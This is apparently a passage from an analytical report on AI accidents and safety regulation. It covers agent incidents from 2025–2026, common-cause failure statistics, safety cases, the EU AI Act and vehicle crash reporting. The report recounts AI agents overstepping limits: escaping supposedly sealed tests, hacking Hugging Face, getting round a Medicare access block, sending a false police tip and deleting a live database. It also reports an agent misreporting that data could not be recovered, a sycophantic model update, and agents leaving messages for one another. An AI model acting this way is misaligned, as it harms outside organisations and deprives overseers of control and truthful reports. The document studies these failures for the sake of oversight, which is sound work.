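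Sometimes a system works acceptably until its provider changes it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence that had limited flattery. The automated test results looked fine, and a trial group of users liked the new version. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it. The update was harmful partly because it gave the model a worse objective, so one accident can involve more than one failure mode.

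Human oversight can fail even when the person checking gets the answer right. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school near Baltimore raised an alert about a 16-year-old holding an empty crisp packet. The school district's security staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and told the school's police officer, who called for support, and armed police handcuffed the boy. The supplier, Omnilert, maintained that the process had worked as intended. The correction did not reach the person who was about to act. Leveson's method looks for this kind of missing feedback, whereas a fault tree might have included only a reviewer's failure to spot the mistake.

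Finally, an agent may do something that nobody told it to do. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, and had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Replit apologised and moved to separate customers' live databases from the ones their agents use for development, which it could do without finding out why the model had ignored the instruction.

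### The agent incidents of 2026

Much larger uninstructed actions became known in 2026. The five cases below all happened while OpenAI or Anthropic was testing its own models, and none involved a customer using a product. The models still count as deployed because they acted on real outside systems.

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The models got out and looked for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to this search and to the models' persistence. The models rarely gave up, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly.

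By 11 July, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own internal systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to make the connection the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing.

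#### Three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of 141,006 of its own test sessions on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found that three of its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests*, 2026). Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it made the incidents public on 30 July.

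The models were doing exercises in which they had to find hidden information on simulated networks. Anthropic told them in its instructions they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left them connected. In Leveson's terms, the people in control had a wrong picture of the system, and they passed it on to the models.

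#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked the agent's access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

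OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, the company told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal.

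The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of past model activity begun after the Hugging Face incident. It told the responsible agency on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

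#### The police tip and the visa applications

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October involved ordinary web forms. In one, on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing as though it had seen someone who matched a description. The police system treated the message as spam, so it never reached the detectives. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

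The model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The other incident began when a practice copy of a US government form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications this way in May and August, but the department did not process them because all were incomplete. Anthropic discovered its October cases in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude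 AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

#### How long discovery took

| Affected organisation | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the organisation found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July, by itself |
| Three organisations | From April | By 24 July (12 weeks or more after the earliest case) | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach |
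| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (54 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) |
| US State Department | May and August | Late September | By 9 October |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed an intrusion before the developer told it. Its discovery led to others. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI found the Australian breach in its own wider review. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the year's incidents only through independent researchers and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below their reporting threshold. There may therefore have been more incidents than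 those now known.

It is unclear how far these incidents predict what customers' agents will do. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's hacking exercises lacked some of its standard ones, so the tests may exaggerate the danger of released products. But the developers had full transcripts of what their models did and still took weeks to notice the incidents. A small business that uses an agent to handle its paperwork might keep no transcripts and never discover a similar incident.

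"Uninstructed action" also covers several different problems here. The police tip resulted from a gap in the instructions, which a longer list of prohibitions could have closed. In Australia, the agent went around a clear refusal, so another written prohibition might have made no difference. The three organisations would have been safe if someone had checked the internet connection.

### One flaw in a thousand hospitals

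Each of these incidents came from one developer's tests. When thousands of organisations rely on the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A small calculation shows why an average can hide it.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use triage software, and each has a 0.1% chance each month of a failure serious enough to harm patients. If every hospital has a different tool and the tools fail independently, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a month. If all the hospitals use one model and any failure affects all of them at once, the expected number is still 1 a month, but each month there is a 0.1% chance of 1,000 failures and a 99.9% chance of none.

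The two cases differ in variance, which measures how far the monthly number tends to fall from its average. With *n* hospitals and a failure probability *p*, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*), or about 1, for independent tools and *n*²*p*(1 − *p*), or about 1,000, for the shared model.

| | Independent tools | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | About 1 | About 1,000 |
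| Chance of a month with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a month | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years with no failures | Practically zero | 89% |

If the tool fails at all 1,000 hospitals at once, it probably does more than 1,000 times the harm of a failure at one hospital, because ambulances can't take patients to another hospital where the tool still works.

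The last row of the table shows the most awkward result for a regulator. With independent tools, about 120 failures would occur over ten years, and investigators could learn from each one. With the shared model, the regulator would most likely see no failures in that time, even though the average risk is the same.

Real products fall in between, since hospitals configure their software differently and may use several models. If ρ is the correlation between failures at any two hospitals, the variance becomes *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the variance from about 1 to about 11.

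A shared model might well fail less often, because one well-funded developer can test it more thoroughly than 1,000 small firms could test theirs. If the failure probability were ten times lower, the expected number of failures would fall to 0.1 a month, but when the model did fail, it would still affect every hospital.

Conventional software has already failed in many places at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks. A flaw in an AI model may be harder to notice. It might cause the same mistake with the same rare kind of patient in every hospital that uses the model, a few times a year in each. Staff would see what looked like isolated errors, and only someone who compared the hospitals would notice the common cause.

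### What this means for regulation

When several products use the same model, it is important to know which products they are. Without anything like aviation's parts records, a health regulator that learns of a flaw in a language model may have no list of the triage tools that use it, and the hospitals may not know whether their own tools do.

An approval that applies to one version of a product means less when the product changes often. The GPT-4o update also showed that testing each change separately is not enough, because OpenAI's changes caused the damage in combination. Someone has to test the version that users will get, and repeat the test for each update.

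Investigators also have trouble making an AI system repeat its mistake. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and their answers can vary even with this randomness turned off. In a 2025 experiment at the company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and colleagues asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The cause was the way servers group requests from different users. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time an investigation starts. Failure to reproduce a mistake therefore does not prove that the system was sound, and investigators need a record of what it did at the time.

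Open-ended use makes it hard to list the hazards beforehand. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the downloads were of tools for unconstrained settings, most of which let an agent take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's AI law for choosing which models to cover by the resources used to train them. They would look at how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and which tools it can operate. This seems right for accidents, because a model that is harmless when it only drafts letters can be dangerous when it can also send them.

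Software has one large advantage over aircraft in that a provider can repair every copy it hosts within hours. Airlines had to wait 20 months for US permission to fly the 737 MAX again. But the advantage disappears when people run a model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point out that the developers of downloadable models often cannot observe incidents involving those models, and cannot force anyone to install a correction. Even a repair that reaches every machine may come too late. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians then had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand.

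A fast repair can also remove the signs of a problem before anyone has understood its cause. In early July, two weeks before OpenAI linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face, the models' activity knocked out one of the company's internal services. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The rebuild happened to erase the messages the agents had been leaving for one another there, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

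## Showing that a system is safe enough before it is used

Regulators of dangerous industries ask for proof of safety before a product is used, because repairs made after an accident come too late for the people already hurt. They usually want an analysis of the hazards, a limit on tolerable risk, evidence that the product stays within that limit, and control over later changes. In some industries, the company must also combine these in a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough for a stated use. An AI provider can attempt each of these, but the evidence is the hardest part to produce, largely for statistical reasons.

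### Hazards

Engineers begin a hazard analysis by defining what the system includes, who will use it and for what. They then list the hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the risk from the others and log what they did. The triage firm might list a heart attack ranked too low, notes attached to the wrong patient, and a server failure on a busy night. It could remove one hazard by never letting the software send a patient home.

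Showing that a system is safe is harder when a firm builds its product on another company's language model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no standard way for a company to list what its AI system depends on, or to say who is responsible where the components meet. It also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. The EU AI Act helps only a little. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks, but *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) points out that the Act never lists the sources of risk peculiar to AI. The paper tries to extract such a list from the Act's requirements.

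### Tolerable risk

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) emphasises that the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets this figure. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

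Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead. A model that reaches a threshold, such as the ability to help substantially with a serious cyberattack, must have stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible and often neglects the circumstances that make it likely. Capability thresholds would also miss accidents caused by too little capability, such as those that happen because a triage tool is bad at recognising heart attacks.

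Some developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Under this test, risk can rise steadily even though every release passes. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. A fixed limit would prevent this, but developers have been slow to set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its framework ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

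The AI Act requires that the risk left after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number. In a hospital, the obvious starting point is the nurses' own error rate, which was one missed heart attack in 200 in the earlier example. For a general-purpose assistant that writes code, gives medical advice and books flights, it is hard even to decide what the rate should measure.

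### How many clean uses it takes

Suppose a provider tries a system on *n* representative cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

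| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | About 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years of flying |

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Driverless taxi services have since built up long records on public roads, but much of that evidence was gathered when the cars were already carrying passengers.

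Aircraft manufacturers reach such low failure rates with fault trees and independent backups rather than 342,000 years of test flights. An AI provider can also add backups around a neural network. Suppose a separate check, such as a heart tracing for every patient over 40, catches 99 in 100 of the triage tool's mistakes. The tool then needs a failure rate of only one in 10,000 for the two together to reach one in a million. A run of 30,000 cases without a failure would roughly support that, compared with the 3 million needed without the check. This again assumes that the tool and the check fail independently, so someone would have to test the check on the patients the tool misses.

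Demanding a perfect record can also lead a regulator to reject a good system. The triage tool misses one heart attack in 500, which is better than the nurses, but it would get through 600 heart attacks without a mistake only 30% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few mistakes is fairer. With 2,400 heart attacks and up to six mistakes allowed, the tool would pass about four times in five, while a tool no better than the nurses would pass less than once in 20. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise advises testers to limit both kinds of error, accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one, when they choose the size of a test. Finding enough cases is difficult. If one emergency patient in 100 has a heart attack, testers would need the records of 240,000 patients to find 2,400 heart attacks.

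### What a change does to the result

All of these figures depend on the test cases resembling the real ones. Suppose the tool misses one heart attack in 1,000 when the patient has chest pain and one in 50 when the patient does not. If 5% of the heart attacks in the test came without chest pain, the tool misses about one in 500 overall. At a hospital with many elderly patients, where the share might be 30%, the same tool would miss about one in 150, a higher rate than the nurses had in the original comparison.

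*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes a partial remedy of dividing the cases into classes and re-weighting the test results by how often each class occurs in real use. A hospital could do this with its own patient records. But re-weighting works only for differences that someone has recorded, and the estimated rate for a class with few test cases is still uncertain.

Testers can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure they have not yet seen. If 3,000 test sessions turned up 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is roughly 12 in 3,000. This method, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, works because many one-off failures suggest that there are more to find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance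 that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results. The researchers checked the bound by treating 4,961 recorded sessions as if they were every possible session and repeatedly drawing 3,000 of them at random, so that they could calculate the true chance. Sessions with real users are not random draws from past sessions, so the bound is of little use for predicting failures that come from a new group of users or a new attack.

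An update raises a different problem, because the existing record covers only the old version. Suppose hospitals use the triage tool on 1,000 heart attacks a month and it misses none. After a year, the record supports a failure rate below one in 4,000. If the developer replaces the model every month, each version has only its own 1,000 cases, which support a failure rate below one in 333. The developer can rerun its old tests on each new version, which helps as long as nobody has used those cases to train or adjust the model.

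Older industries learned from accidents to control how they make changes. In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded and killed 28 people after staff had bypassed a reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. American rules for chemical plants now require a written review of each change, except when workers replace a part with one that meets the same specification. This exception keeps the system workable, since most maintenance consists of such replacements. AI has no obvious equivalent to the exception, because a new version of a language model may behave differently in ways its specification does not mention.

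Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For the triage tool, the assumptions would include the language model's version, so the firm would have to know when it changes.

### Safety cases

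Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to offshore oil, railways and defence. The triage firm's case might start with the claim that in adult emergency departments the tool ranks fewer than one in 200 heart attacks too low. The firm would support this claim with an argument, for instance that the test patients resemble the hospital's own and that a nurse can always overrule the ranking, and would support the argument with test results and training records. A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true.

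AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their most advanced models, mainly about catastrophic risks. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a good understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

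Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument but identify basic gaps. The case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research group or by a company with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers found no published hazard analysis and no account of how long the conclusion would hold, even though the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities and the developer was working to increase some of them.

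The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. A single faulty update from CrowdStrike caused worldwide disruption under ordinary oversight, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to support their point. If an honest mistake can get past the usual checks, a deliberate one might too. The reviewers add that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm, and a case about scheming does not address that.

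In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In their view, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous in it. The three also criticise counting only harms that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that flatters its users may do psychological harm far below that level, and it is unclear at what point the same flaw would become a hazard.

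Others doubt that AI companies should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the format harms people's reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. The worry is that someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will stop looking for signs that it is not. This happened with the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety" and reply that a proper safety case begins early and collects evidence about risk throughout development.

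For ordinary accidents, the format seems useful when the claim is narrow. An outsider can check a claim about heart attacks in adult emergency departments because it specifies the patients, the setting and the error rate. The claim "This model will not cause severe harm" specifies none of these, and a more elaborate supporting argument does not make up for the omission.

### The EU AI Act as product law

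The EU AI Act is the most ambitious legal attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It follows European product law, under which manufacturers must show that a product meets set requirements before they sell it, and an outside body sometimes checks. Its main safety duties cover only "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical records, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. The legislators defined the levels of risk in advance, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, so providers do not calculate their own.

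A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use. The listed uses fall into eight areas, including recruitment, education and essential services, and include the triage of emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment of that product.

A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although saving fuel is not a safety purpose, the AI is still a safety component if the appliance is built so that a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that schedules the heating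 around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the family cold or with a larger bill. Considering the effects of failure is sensible because a provider can choose how to describe a product's purpose but has less control over what happens when the product fails. A test based on purpose alone could have missed MCAS, which Boeing added to improve handling.

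In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus. Components used only for non-safety functions, such as convenience or efficiency, are now excluded from the definition of a safety component, but a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

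| Why the system is high-risk | Examples | Main rules | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its use is on the Act's list | Recruitment software, emergency triage | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| It belongs to a product in Section A of the Act's first annex | Gas appliances, lifts, toys, medical devices | The AI Act together with product law | 2 August 2028 |
| It belongs to a product in Section B of that annex | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Product law, with AI requirements to be added | 2 August 2028 for machinery; no single date for the others |

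The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so for a factory robot, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law that give a level of protection consistent with the Act's. The triage tool may fall into two rows, as a listed use and as a medical device. If it does, the provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, though the earlier date presumably applies.

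Systems already on the market need to comply only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This spares firms from certifying old products again, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when a better one exists. When the triage firm must comply will depend largely on whether a new language model counts as a significant change in design.

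### Systems without a single purpose

Whether a system is on the list of high-risk uses depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This works well for a triage tool, but a general-purpose assistant can rank patients, mark exams and sort job applications, and its provider may intend none of these uses.

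Under the draft guidelines, this depends on how the provider presents the system. If the provider offers it for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes it. Under the draft, authorities should also assess linked agents or modules as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, according to a commentary published by Mondaq. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, Secure Privacy reports.

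This approach leaves a provider with two options. It can accept high-risk status and try to show that one assistant is accurate enough for every listed use. The rule of three cannot be applied in that case, because no test sample can represent everything the assistant might be asked to do. Or it can clearly exclude the high-risk uses in all its materials, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets as the way to avoid the classification. Most providers will probably prefer this, but some hospital staff will use the assistant for triage anyway.

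Under the Act, a hospital that changes the purpose of an assistant so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The company that made the assistant must normally help by handing over documents, giving access for tests and disclosing known failure modes. Under the omnibus, however, the company has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. That statement also frees the company from the high-risk rules. The exception makes sense because a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but the hospital would then have to prove the safety of a system it knows very little about.

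### Sector rules or duties on the model

One response is to rely more on each sector's regulator. A medical regulator knows how much harm a missed heart attack does, can compare a product with the performance of nurses and doctors, and can ask for tests on real patients. It would also judge the product in the setting where it is used, which largely determines how dangerous a model is. The omnibus partly takes this approach. Besides transferring machinery, it lets the Commission lift particular duties under the AI Act where a sector's own law protects people equally well.

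Sector rules leave no regulator responsible for the model itself. If triage tools, tutoring software and lift controls shared a flaw, it would fall to three authorities, and perhaps none of them would have the power to examine the cause. Only the developer can test the model thoroughly, tell every customer about a flaw and correct it. Without duties that cover the model, every firm that rents it must repeat much of the same testing from outside, with less information.

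The EU has had separate duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recounts that the Council and Parliament added them after the Commission's original proposal. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how, including who in the company is responsible for each risk and who independently checks the work. These duties concentrate on large-scale dangers and on models with broad, advanced capabilities, so a modest model that ranks patients badly would fall well outside them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that even a biology model which could make bioweapons easier to develop seems to fall outside the definition of the models covered.

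The two approaches are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. A sector regulator is best placed to set the tolerable error rate and judge the finished product. The developer should disclose the model's known failure modes, provide a stable version to test and give notice before that version changes, because nobody else can. The omnibus already requires written agreements on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model. Requiring those agreements to cover notice of updates would be a fairly small step.

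Neither approach would easily have covered the agent incidents of 2026, because those models were still being tested and weren't part of a product in any sector. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its computer security and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors might then have checked whether the test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic believed were sealed really were, which testing the models alone could not have shown.

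## What happened when vehicle and medical-device rules were applied to AI

Two American regulators have handled AI accidents for years under laws Congress wrote for ordinary machines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars, including driverless ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and has authorised more than 1,300 that use AI. Their experience is the best evidence so far on whether existing safety rules suit AI. The rules have worked better for vehicles than for medical devices.

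### Crash reports for automated cars

Carmakers in the United States do not need federal approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify that it meets the safety standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. To find defects in automated driving, NHTSA issued an order in 2021 that requires many named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must pay attention the whole time.

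| What happened in the crash | Deadline for automated driving | Deadline for Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other damage of $1,000 or less | 15th of the next month, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

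The order closes several loopholes. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it handed back control at the last moment. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes so suddenly that another car swerves into a cyclist. A company must report an alleged crash as soon as it learns of it, even from a news story or a lawsuit, without waiting to verify the facts. Fines for late or untruthful reporting can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series.

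The order also covers prototypes on public roads, which would be a useful precedent for AI models like those behind the agent incidents of 2026.

The 2025 amendment relaxed some of these duties. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, and had to report Level 2 crashes that ended with a tow truck. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, criticised the change and said the government should be strengthening the programme.

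Crash reports can alert NHTSA to a pattern but cannot show which system is safer. The order does not require companies to report how many miles each fleet drove, so 50 crashes could reflect a dangerous system or a heavily used one. Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about, so a firm with better data can look less safe. A robotaxi firm collects recordings from cars it owns, while a carmaker may not learn of a crash in a car it sold unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that outside researchers would need to work out why a system failed: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

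Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its data indicate that over 170 million miles its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Human drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance, so the mileage is still too small to prove much about fatal crashes.

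### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over to clear the lane. Pulling over is a sensible precaution after most minor collisions, but in this case the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

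Cruise's staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning, but did not mention the dragging when they met NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had meant to show officials the video instead of describing the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had often kept officials from seeing it properly. The California department said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging.

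California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to compete.

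The fines were tiny compared with that investment. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in California within weeks. NHTSA had no equivalent permit to withdraw. The case also shows how much incident reporting depends on the company's honesty. The omission became known quickly because the accident happened on a city street, several agencies were asking questions, and a complete video existed. An error inside a hospital's software would usually leave outsiders much less evidence.

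### Recalls by software update

In American vehicle law, a recall requires a manufacturer to tell the regulator about a safety defect and correct it free of charge. A company can do this without bringing the cars in, by sending new software to the whole fleet, as Waymo has done repeatedly.

| Recall filed | Defect | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 2,895 | Most known incidents came after the update |
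| April 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Temporary update on the day of the first known incident; full correction still in development in May |
| June 2026 | Entering closed motorway construction zones | 3,871 | No motorway driving until Waymo had a correction |

The flooding case shows how fast a software recall can be. On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the whole fleet the same day, without having to contact customers because it owns every car (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). The recall over construction zones followed at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). In both cases Waymo limited where its cars could go before it knew how to correct their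 behaviour. Restricting a system's use is often the best immediate response to an AI failure, because it can be done before anyone understands the failure.

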